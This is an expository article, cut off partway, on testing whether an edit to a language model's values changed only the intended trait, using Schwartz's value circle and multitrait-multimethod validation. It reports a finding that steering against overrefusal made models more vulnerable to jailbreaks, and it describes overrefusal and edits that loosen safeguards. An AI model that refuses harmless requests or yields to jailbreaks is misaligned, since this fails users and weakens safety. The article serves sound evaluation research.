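# Showing That a Value Edit Changed Only the Intended Trait in a Language Model

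## What a value edit is, and what "only the intended trait" claims

A value edit is a deliberate change to one value or character trait of a language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. A developer might want a model to defer less to its user, or to refuse fewer harmless requests, without changing its other habits. Researchers mainly make such edits by adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, altering a small part of its weights (the numbers that training sets), or training it further on chosen examples. Anyone who reports that an edit changed only the intended trait is claiming both that this trait changed and that nothing else did.

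### Values and traits as patterns of response

The best-known definition of a human value comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts values into ten basic kinds. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates his definition of a value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life.

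It is unclear whether a language model has goals in the sense this definition requires. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) objects that questionnaires written for people presume agency and coherent preferences about the world, and instead defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in the text it generates. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, similarly uses psychological constructs to describe systematic patterns of responses that psychological tests can detect, without making claims about inner states. Here, a value is therefore a stable tendency in what a model endorses, chooses and writes. "Trait" is broader and includes habits such as curiosity or terseness that few people would call values.

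Calling a model's traits "stable" is contestable. Psychologists distinguish traits, which endure, from states, which pass, and Ye and colleagues collect evidence that the same model can show different personality traits under different system instructions or on different topics. Any claim about a model's value should therefore specify the range of prompts it covers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested across such a range by giving 18 models two personality questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of short biography and item wording. They also warned that a model that gives agreeable answers on a questionnaire may not behave agreeably in other tasks.

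Later work supports the warning. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that ten leading models endorsed on a standard questionnaire with the values their choices expressed in 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and finds an average correlation of only 0.32. The correlation for the 47 human participants was 0.41, so the gap is not unique to models. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between the values models state and the dialogue they then write, even when they reason explicitly first. The most troubling result for value editing comes from *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which finds that the internal directions that shift a model's self-reports about risk-taking are geometrically separate from those that shift its behaviour. An edit could therefore change a model's self-reports without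 changing its behaviour.

### The three kinds of edit

A model converts text into long lists of numbers, the activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to them at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at that layer for a given token, v is the direction associated with the trait, α is the strength of the push, and h′ is what the next layer receives. The direction v is often computed as a difference of means, which is the average activation on prompts that express the behaviour minus the average on prompts that suppress it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale v to unit length, include a further factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and add the result at every token of the prompt and answer. This doesn't change the weights, so removing the vector restores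 the original model. The text degenerates if α is too large, so Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of usable strengths for each behaviour.

Weight editing grew up around facts. The standard case replaces one item of knowledge, such as the name of the US president, and leaves the model's knowledge of the British prime minister alone. In their survey Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write the task as a constrained optimisation:

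minimise the expected loss L(f\*(x), y\*) over prompts x within the edit's scope,
subject to f\*(x) = f(x) for every prompt x outside it.

The original model is f, the edited model is f\*, y\* is the new answer, and L measures how far the edited model's output is from y\*. One family of methods pursues this goal by finding the parameters that store the fact and changing only those. The formula is harder to apply to values because, while a fact has a fairly clear set of questions that ask for it, it is much less clear whether a question about office dress codes is within the scope of an edit to Conformity. Still, the constraint is as exact a statement as anyone has given of what "nothing else changed" would mean.

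Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new data, either example answers to imitate or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Arora and colleagues used pairs from four existing preference datasets. They had a language model list the values that each answer expressed, and kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed the value they wanted. If that answer was the rejected one, they swapped the labels. They then trained eight open-weight models on each of fifteen values with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. This procedure has no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' constraint, so if the empathetic answers in the data also happen to be longer or more flattering, training can reinforce length and flattery too.

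### Scoring a change

To show that a trait changed, an evaluator needs scores from before and after the edit. Multiple-choice answers are easy to count, but most recent work scores free text with an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers against a written rubric. Ong and colleagues had a judge rate every answer from 1 to 4 on each behaviour, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 2 and 40% to a score of 3, the result would be 2.4. A second judge from another model family rescored a subset of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

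Such agreement is evidence that the judges are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right, since two models may make the same mistakes. Arora and colleagues checked their labelling model against people. Annotators confirmed the label in 99% of the sampled answers marked for violence, but in only 38% of those marked for empathy. The researchers explain that chatbots are empathetic by default, so readers notice empathy only when an answer goes beyond the usual. Scores may therefore be least reliable for a model's most ordinary virtues, which is a problem because those are often the traits an edit should leave unchanged.

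Raw scores from different scales do not compare. A drop of half a point could be large on a four-point rubric and trivial on a hundred-point test. Researchers therefore often report a standardised change:

d = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Conformity score falls from 4.2 to 3.0 and that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then d = −0.8. The usual version of this statistic is Cohen's d, and many papers report it without the sign and state the direction in words. For example, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that a model trained to be compassionate toward animals became less compassionate than the untrained base model after fine-tuning on helpfulness data (d = 1.12). Fine-tuning on coding data instead left no significant difference from the base model.

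Standardising lets us compare the intended effect with the unintended ones. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector built to change persistence moved the measure of persistence by d = 0.52 and the measure of autonomy by d = 1.29. But if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the standard deviation is tiny and a trivial shift produces a large d, so reports should also give the raw change.

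### Efficacy and selectivity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides the claim into efficacy, which is whether an intervention alters the target property, and specificity, which is whether it alters only that property. Specificity is also called selectivity, or locality in research on editing facts. The target trait is the one an edit is meant to change. A non-target trait is any other trait measured before and after the edit, and an off-target effect is a change that the edit causes in a non-target trait.

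Efficacy is easier to show than selectivity because a finite test can support it. The evaluator picks some measures of the target, preferably of different kinds (psychologists call agreement among them convergent validity), and looks for a change. Selectivity is a claim about every other value, every skill and every prompt that anyone might type. No number of passed tests can prove it, because a single counterexample would refute it. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for edits to facts. Their constraint covers all prompts outside the edit's scope, a space they call excessively large or even infinite, so in practice researchers check a sample of outside prompts fixed beforehand. For traits, Ong and colleagues went further than most by scoring 67 behaviours on six sets of prompts, which took about 128,000 generated answers per model, but their results still cover only the behaviours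 on a chosen list.

Goyal and Daumé's main case shows what a short list of checks can miss. Models trained for safety often refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered models of up to eight billion parameters to reduce this overrefusal. The steered models kept their general abilities, meaning fluency and scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, and largely kept refusing openly harmful requests. But when the researchers put a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front of the same harmful requests, the steered models complied substantially more often than the unsteered ones, even when the steering method had explicitly controlled for refusal. An evaluator who ran only the first two checks would have called the edit selective. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering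 methods and benchmarks and credited none with a jailbreak check of this kind.

A defensible claim of selectivity is therefore limited to specified non-target traits, measurement methods, and a range of prompts, and it states how large a change would have counted as a failure.

### An edit to lower Conformity

Conformity, one of Schwartz's ten values, makes a good running example. *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz's overview of the theory, defines it as holding back from acts and urges that would probably hurt or upset other people and go against what society expects. The 2012 refinement splits it into compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations, and avoidance of upsetting other people. For a model, Conformity is the weight it gives to rules and to what others expect of it in its ratings, choices and prose. Someone might well want less of it in an assistant that agrees with whatever the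 majority thinks.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) made this kind of edit to three open models. They wrote 594 short statements expressing the ten values and turned them into about 16,000 survey questions. Each model first rated, from 1 to 6, how much the statements motivated its actions. The researchers then changed every Conformity rating to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned the model on the result. As a sham edit, they also trained a control copy on the same questions with no ratings changed.

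On Conformity statements that the models had not seen in training, ratings fell by 1.88 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.32 for Falcon3 7B and 3.13 for Qwen3 8B. Ratings for the other nine values moved by about 0.4 points on average in each model. Nie and colleagues also gave the models 500 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel where Conformity was at stake, and measured whether the verdicts shifted towards those a less conforming judge would favour. The verdicts did not shift that way in any of the three models, and the average shift was slightly in the opposite direction. So the edit looks strong and fairly clean on the ratings, but even its effect on Conformity depends on how it is measured. The 0.4-point average could also hide a large change in one value. If each of the nine values had the same number of statements, one could have moved by 3.6 points while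 the other eight did not change, and the average would still be 0.4.

A test made up only of Conformity questions can't distinguish a model that has become less conformist from one that has become careless about restraints in general, which can be called broad loosening. Suppose two models both score one standard deviation lower on Conformity after an edit. The first will tell a user that a dress code is pointless and that the majority is wrong about something, but it still keeps confidences and declines to help with fraud. The second is just as blunt about the dress code, but it also passes on secrets, makes up sources and helps with the fraud.

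Schwartz's definition makes the confusion easy because it counts holding back from harm as part of Conformity. But he notes that Benevolence, the concern for people one deals with often, supports much of the same considerate behaviour. Benevolent people cooperate because they have made others' welfare their own concern, while conforming people cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. A selective edit would weaken the conforming reason for considerate behaviour and leave the benevolent one in place. Checking this requires scores for other traits, such as honesty, benevolence and the refusal of harmful requests.

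## Deciding in advance which other traits may move

Before seeing any results, an evaluator has to decide which other traits to score and which changes in them would count against the edit. Suppose an edit lowers Conformity and raises Self-Direction, the value of independent thought and action. A supporter of the edit can say that less conformity simply means more independence, while a critic can say that the edit changed a second value. Both accounts fit the result, so without a prediction written beforehand, each side can choose the one that suits it.

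Chance makes this worse, because an evaluator who scores 40 traits and accepts a change as real if it would arise by luck one time in twenty should expect about two false alarms even if the edit affected none of them. The evaluator may then be tempted to dismiss two real changes as bad luck, or to report only the traits that showed no change. The list should therefore give, for each non-target trait, the direction it may move and the largest change that will still count as no change (the equivalence margin).

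### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory of values is the obvious source of such predictions because it describes how values relate to one another. Schwartz (2022) explains that pursuing one value tends to serve some other values and work against others. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, defying authority suits both Self-Direction and Stimulation (the value of novelty and excitement) but conflicts with Conformity. Placing compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart produces a circle. Self-Direction and Stimulation are opposite the conservation values (Security, Conformity and Tradition). Power and Achievement are opposite Benevolence and Universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Hedonism falls between Stimulation and Achievement.

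The borders between values on this circle are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz has always described the circle as a continuum, and the 2012 refinement divides it into 19 narrower values. The rule-following half of Conformity sits near Tradition and the security of society because all three involve deference to institutions. The half about not upsetting people sits nearer Benevolence because it makes people consider what others want. Self-Direction in action lies opposite rule-following, since someone who always follows the rules has little freedom to decide what to do.

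Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, turn the circle into numbers. They use 20 values, the 19 plus a category for objectivity that earlier research on written arguments had added, and space them equally, 18 degrees apart. For two values that are k steps apart by the shorter way round, the predicted relation is

T = cos(18° × k)

This equals 1 for a value and itself, 0 for values at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Applied to the rule-following half of Conformity, the formula gives:

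| Steps away | Predicted relation | Values at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Tradition; Conformity: Interpersonal |
| 2 | 0.81 | Security: Societal; Humility |
| 3 | 0.59 | Security: Personal; Benevolence: Dependability |
| 4 | 0.31 | Face (protecting one's public image); Benevolence: Caring |
| 5 | 0 | Power: Resources; Universalism: Concern |
| 6 | −0.31 | Power: Dominance; Universalism: Nature |
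| 7 | −0.59 | Achievement; Universalism: Tolerance |
| 8 | −0.81 | Hedonism; Universalism: Objectivity |
| 9 | −0.95 | Stimulation; Self-Direction: Thought |
| 10 | −1 | Self-Direction: Action |

If an edit lowers Conformity, the values with positive numbers should fall with it and those with negative numbers should rise. The cosines predict the order of these changes better than their size. Schwartz and colleagues caution that the distances around the circle may be unequal and that values drawn as opposites do not always conflict the most. Some positions are also uncertain. In more than half of the samples given one of the older questionnaires, concern for nature changed places with Benevolence and ended up next to Humility.

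Even with the circle in hand, an evaluator still has to decide how much movement to accept, and there are three defensible answers.

### No other value may move

Under the strict rule, every other value should stay where it was. This rule extends Wang and colleagues' constraint from facts to values, and Nie and colleagues built it into their training data. It needs no theory of values, and it is faithful to the developer's request, since a developer who asks for less Conformity has not asked for less Tradition.

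Measures of neighbouring values overlap. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the ten values have fuzzy boundaries and that some questionnaire items express two of them. They count respect for one's parents under Conformity, for example, but it also bears on Tradition. An edit that lowered only Conformity would therefore still lower the Tradition score a little. Rankings create a similar problem, because if one value moves down, others have to move up. The strict standard would fail nearly any edit that worked if it were applied to every value. It makes more sense for traits whose meaning does not overlap with the target's.

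### Other values may move as they do in people

A more lenient evaluator would accept changes that follow the circle. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports what amounts to a value edit on people. University students ranked 16 values by importance. Most then saw an invented ranking, presented as the average of their fellow students' rankings, that put one group of values at the top. These participants wrote an explanation of why students might care about those values, while a control group did an unrelated memory task. Everyone then ranked 16 different values, so nobody could copy the ranking they had seen.

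Students whom the researchers had nudged towards conservation raised other conservation values by 2.74 places on average and lowered openness values by 2.17. Their self-transcendence and self-enhancement values, which lie at right angles to the dimension running from conservation to openness, moved no more than the control group's. The other three nudges produced the same pattern. This is good evidence for the circle as a theory of change. When some values rise in a ranking, others must fall, but they need not be the opposing ones, and the invented ranking had placed opposing and unrelated values at about the same level.

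There is little other evidence of this kind. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 experiments, of which 14 tried to change only self-transcendence values and just four considered the whole value system. The large international surveys behind the circle mostly show which values go together across people, not what happens when one person's values change.

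Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether the circle describes language models. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a given value and one that is neutral about it. They then used 200 questions per value to build steering vectors by seven methods. Four methods derive the vector from differences between the model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three search for any vector that makes the model more likely to give the value-expressing answer, regardless of how that vector relates to the model's usual activations.

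Their test of geometry was to subtract the average of the 20 vectors from each one, compute the cosine between every pair, and correlate the 190 results with the circle's predictions. In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, a model without the further training that produces an assistant, the rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.51 for vectors built from activation differences. They were 0.03 to 0.12 for vectors optimised on outputs, and none of those differed significantly from zero. The model's raw activations, with no steering at all, gave 0.22. Yet the two families did similarly well on the value they were meant to raise, with gains of 9 to 12 percentage points for the difference methods and 6 to 10 for the others. (The comparison is less even on Llama 3.1 8B, where three of the four difference methods gained 18 to 20 points and the output-optimised ones only 6 to 8.)

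Their test of behaviour matters more for value edits. They steered towards each value in turn and recorded how much more or less often the model chose the value-expressing answer for every value. This fills a 20 by 20 transfer matrix, where the entry T[b, b′] is the change in value b′ under steering towards value b. Leaving out each value's effect on itself, there are 380 entries. Some vectors are strong and raise almost everything, and some values are easy to raise with almost any vector. Two-way centring removes both effects:

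T_res[b, b′] = T[b, b′] − (mean of row b) − (mean of column b′) + (overall mean)

As an invented example, suppose that steering towards Conformity raises Tradition by 6 points. The same vector raises values by 4 points on average, Tradition gains 3 points on average across all the vectors, and the overall mean is 2 points. The residual is 6 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 1 point, so most of the gain did not come from a special link between Conformity and Tradition.

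Abootorabi and colleagues then multiplied each residual by the cosine for that pair of values and averaged the products. The score is high when neighbouring values rise and opposing values fall. Vectors built from activation differences scored well, and output-optimised vectors scored close to zero. A second measure tracked how steadily the effects declined with distance around the circle, regardless of their size. On Qwen, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for the difference methods and from 0.08 to 0.20 for the other methods. On Llama, the output-optimised methods scored below zero, so they tended to raise opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

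The way a developer builds an edit therefore affects which other values move, even when the effect on the target is the same. An evaluator can use the residuals in the centred matrix to check whether the spillover follows the circle, but should judge selectivity from the raw matrix, because only the raw matrix shows how much spillover there was. If a vector lowered all twenty values by the same amount, centring would remove the whole effect.

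The circle also has limits as a forecast for models. A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in similarity between vectors unexplained. After instruction tuning, which turns a base model into the kind of assistant developers mostly edit, the best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 and the simplest difference method's from 0.46 to 0.24. Some of the agreement may also come from the data, because many of the source arguments are labelled with several values, and neighbouring values that share examples would get similar vectors for that reason alone. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the best method's correlation dropped to 0.31, although the correlation for raw activations also dropped and the gap between the two families remained. Finally, the matrix records steering towards each value, so using it to forecast an edit that lowers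 Conformity assumes that the pattern simply reverses.

The lenient standard has a more practical problem. Dependability and caring, the two halves of Benevolence, are on Conformity's side of the circle, and Schwartz's questionnaires count honesty as a Benevolence value. An edit that made a model less rule-bound, less dependable and slightly less honest would therefore fit the pattern of the circle. That might be natural in a person, but in an assistant it looks very much like broad loosening.

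### Human theory may be the wrong yardstick

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, argue that models organise values in their own way. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, questionnaires on 17 values. Each model answered as 100 invented characters and once with no character, under each of 25 internal manipulations. Each manipulation used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, and amplified one feature by a factor of 100. From each model's 2,525 score profiles, a causal discovery algorithm inferred a graph whose arrows run from values that seem to drive change to the values they affect.

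The researchers then tested the graph on 25 new characters and new questions. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in the model's own graph also changed in 57% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and the type of steering. For a reference graph, the range was 43% to 51%. The widest gap was for Llama under feature steering, at 74% compared with 49%.

This supports learning the map from the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model differs from people. GPT-4o wrote the reference graph without human data, after being told to follow Schwartz's theory and common sense. Several of the 17 "values", such as Anxiety Disorder and Breadth of Interest, have no place on Schwartz's circle. The scoring also counted a change in either direction as a success. Even the learned graph predicts poorly which values will stay the same, since the values it marked as unaffected changed in 46%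 to 56% of cases.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models' values are arranged as Schwartz's theory predicts. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) finds that values in the same Schwartz group have similar vectors, but so do Security and Self-Direction, which should conflict under the theory. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses on instruction. The component common to both arranges the ten values much as Schwartz's theory does, but the component that differs does not form a circle. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) finds that agreement with the human structure depended on the prompt and was close under one prompting strategy. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large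 Language Models* (2025) builds a value system from models' own outputs, and its five factors also form a circle. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' values differ from those of respondents to the World Values Survey, but this does not settle the question, because a model could rank the values differently from most people and still have the same neighbours and opposites.

Che and Wu (2026) report perhaps the most relevant result for editing an assistant in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. They studied ten values of the kind developers write into a model's guidelines, using requests that put two of them in conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In five models, one shared internal axis captured much of the contrast between helpfulness or autonomy and protective values such as privacy and honesty. In Qwen2.5 7B, they also steered between two values along directions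 built only from other pairs. Reversing the steering moved the judged balance between the two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

Schwartz's circle has no such axis. If an edit against rule-following moves a model along that axis, several protective values could weaken together, including some far from Conformity on the circle. So the circle is useful for deciding where to look, but it can't be the only guide, and a harmful change isn't acceptable just because it fits the circle. A map of the same model's side effects, such as the one Ong and colleagues made for 67 behaviours, is a better basis for prediction if the evaluator has the resources to make one and it is completed before the edit's results exist.

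### A list in four tiers

No published protocol combines these standards. The list below is a proposal for an edit that lowers both halves of Conformity. It sorts the other 18 values by their average cosine with the two halves. Values at about 0.45 or more are neighbours, those at −0.45 or less are opposites, and those within about 0.15 of zero are unrelated. Whatever its cosine, a trait goes in the safety tier if its position on the circle would otherwise permit a change that a developer would object to. This rule moves Benevolence from the neighbours and Power: Dominance from the opposites into the safety tier.

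| Tier | Traits to score | Prediction to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Tradition, Humility, both kinds of Security | May fall, but by less than Conformity and within a stated limit |
| Opposites | Both kinds of Self-Direction, Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement, Universalism: Tolerance and Objectivity | May rise within a stated limit; a fall counts against the edit |
| Unrelated values | Face, Power: Resources, Universalism: Concern and Nature | No change in either direction |
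| Safety and ability checks | Benevolence, honesty, keeping confidences, Power: Dominance, refusal of harmful requests with and without a jailbreak; knowledge, reasoning, fluency, instruction-following | No worsening |

The unrelated values are the easiest to judge, because they should not move under either the strict standard or the human one. An evaluator who can include only a few value scales should choose at least two of these. The neighbours and opposites are most useful together. If Tradition falls and Self-Direction rises, the edit may have caused only shifts that fit the circle. If both fall, it is more likely that the model now gives lower ratings to everything.

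Ability checks should include subjects close to the edit. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steers Qwen3 8B towards Chinese social values and tests it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores fell most in the humanities, perhaps because those questions have more to do with social and cultural values. A mathematics test alone might not have shown the drop. For Conformity, questions about law and professional ethics are sensible additions, and so are simple formatting instructions, since an edit that weakens Conformity may also make the model less likely to keep to a word limit.

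## Checking that the measures tell the traits apart

Scoring a long list of traits helps only if the scores measure different things. Questionnaire scales labelled Conformity and Tradition, for example, measure the same thing if both mostly reflect how readily a model agrees with any statement. Psychologists have the same problem with tests for people. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed the classic way to detect it.

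Campbell and Fiske argue that every test score mixes the trait with the effects of the method used to measure it, such as the wording of a questionnaire or the habits of a rater. The method's contribution is called method variance. Researchers can't separate the two parts with only one trait and one method, so Campbell and Fiske asked them to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. The resulting table gives evidence of convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and of discriminant validity if measures of different traits are distinct.

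Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between very different ways, with no sharp line between the two. The agreement between Ong and colleagues' two LLM judges is closer to reliability, because both judges rated the same answers.

### The matrix and its blocks

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented numbers for three traits and three methods. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, illustrates them with an imagined study of schoolchildren. Trait A is self-esteem, B is self-disclosure, and C is locus of control (how much control a child feels over events). Method 1 is a written questionnaire, method 2 is a teacher's rating, and method 3 is a parent's rating.

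| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| A2 | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
| A3 | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
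| B3 | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| C3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

Bold type marks correlations between two measures of the same trait. (The values for A2 with A3, 0.67, and B2 with B3, 0.66, belong to this group too.) The table has four kinds of entry:

| Kind of entry | Technical name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability | A1 with itself, 0.89 |
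| Same trait, different methods | Monotrait-heteromethod, or validity value | A1 with A2, 0.57 |
| Different traits, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | A1 with B1, 0.51 |
| Different traits, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A1 with B2, 0.22 |

A measure's correlation with itself is always 1, so the table instead gives an estimate of each measure's reliability, for example from giving the same test twice. These estimates should be the highest numbers in the table. Correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method should generally be the lowest.

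### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske first check that the validity values differ significantly from zero and are large enough to justify looking further. Here they run from 0.45 to 0.67, so all three traits show convergent validity. When real data fail this check, Campbell and Fiske suggest that perhaps neither method measures the trait well, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The mismatch between ratings and verdicts after Nie and colleagues' edit suggests that the last possibility is a serious one for language models.

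Each validity value should also exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. Self-esteem on the questionnaire correlates at 0.57 with the teacher's rating of self-esteem, but at only 0.22 and 0.11 with the teacher's ratings of the other two traits. The teacher's rating of self-esteem correlates at 0.22 and 0.09 with the other two questionnaire scores. All nine validity values pass this test. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed it, even though it may seem too obvious to state.

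The third criterion is harder to meet. A measure should correlate more highly with another method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measures of other traits. The questionnaire meets this criterion, since its self-esteem score correlates at 0.57 and 0.56 with the two adults' ratings of self-esteem, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 for the other questionnaire scores. The teacher's ratings don't, because the self-esteem rating correlates at 0.68 with the teacher's rating of self-disclosure, but at 0.57 with the questionnaire's self-esteem score and 0.67 with the parent's rating of self-esteem. Campbell and Fiske thought such failures were probably typical of research on individual differences.

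Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. The synthetic data satisfy this criterion well, because self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair in every part of the table, although their correlation ranges from 0.22 to 0.68. The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

### What method variance does to the scores

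Method variance can make two traits look related. In the synthetic table, self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate at 0.51 when both scores come from the questionnaire. Replacing the self-disclosure score with the teacher's rating lowers the correlation to 0.22. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference of 0.29 reflects the shared questionnaire.

Campbell and Fiske give an example from a study that measured attitudes toward authority with both interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits. People's attitudes toward their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 within the interviews, but only at 0.19 and 0.08 across the two methods. Attitude toward the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with attitude toward the boss on the checklist. Without the checklist, the interview results might have seemed to confirm a general attitude toward authority.

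Raters can create a similar illusion, which psychologists call the halo effect. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80. Yet rated honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty on a word-association test. An LLM judge could likewise give an answer high marks for every virtue on the rubric because the answer seems good overall.

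Method variance can also make a single trait look better measured than it is. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data on five personality traits from a questionnaire, self-ratings and peer ratings. The questionnaire and the self-ratings agreed well, with an average validity value of 0.52, but the same person had supplied both. The average fell to 0.33 when the questionnaire was compared with the peer ratings, and to 0.39 when the self-ratings were. Two questionnaires given to a language model could likewise agree because they share a method, even if neither measures the trait well.

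A rough calculation puts sizes on these effects. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, apply it to a study in which five raters judged job performance on four dimensions. Correlations that shared neither rater nor dimension averaged 0.29, those that shared only the rater averaged 0.52, and those that shared only the dimension averaged 0.42. The shares of variance are then:

- general factor: 0.29
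- method: 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23
- trait: 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13
- everything else, including random error: 1 − 0.29 − 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.35

The ratings therefore depended more on who gave them than on which dimension was being rated. The same calculation on the synthetic table gives about 0.35 for trait and 0.33 for method. This calculation assumes that trait and method effects are independent, and a single average can hide one very bad measure among several good ones.

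The general factor is harder to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, 21.5% to the form of the questions and 11.5% to the subject matter. The general factor could reflect competence gained from working in an industrial shop, or the multiple-choice format that both versions shared. Only methods that differ more from each other and traits that are more independent could distinguish these explanations. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests every trait of a model with multiple-choice questions can't tell a general disposition from a habit of answering such questions in a certain way.

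### Distinguishable does not mean unrelated

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, define discriminant validity as a correlation between two measures that, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. The correlation need not be zero. Schwartz's theory predicts that Conformity and Tradition correlate positively, so measures that showed no relation between them would be suspect.

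The correction matters because random error makes scores look less related than the underlying traits are. The standard formula is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, give an example in which two scales have an observed correlation of 0.618 and reliabilities of 0.804 and 0.742. The corrected correlation is 0.618 / √(0.804 × 0.742) = 0.80, so the raw correlation makes the traits look more distinct than they are. The same formula raises the correlation between the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91. In a study of rats from Campbell and Fiske's collection, hunger and thirst, as measured by running in an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92. The corrected correlation is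 almost exactly 1, so the wheel measurements could not distinguish hunger from thirst. In an obstruction box, where a rat has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants, the uncorrected correlation between hunger and thirst was only 0.54.

The correction removes random error but not method variance. So a corrected correlation near 1 shows that these measures don't separate the traits, but the traits themselves may still differ.

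The hard part is distinguishing a trait from similar traits. Campbell and Fiske analysed ratings of 22 traits in trainee clinical psychologists and found the results better than most. Assertiveness and talkativeness were among the best-measured traits, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.43 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings. But self-ratings of assertiveness correlated even more highly, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. Showing that a Conformity scale differs from a scale for curiosity about nature would be little evidence that it differs from one for Tradition. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two traits that theory expects to be independent, because a high correlation between them is a clear sign of method variance. Schwartz's values at right angles to Conformity can serve this purpose.

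### Later tools

Few researchers fill in the whole matrix. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed articles published in three management and psychology journals from 2013 to 2016. Of the 105 that assessed discriminant validity, one used a multitrait-multimethod approach. Most of the others relied on techniques that need only one method.

Confirmatory factor analysis is the most ambitious alternative, and researchers can use it with several methods or with one. The analyst specifies beforehand which unobserved factors influence each score, then estimates the strength of each influence from all the correlations together. The version closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning has one factor for each trait and one for each method:

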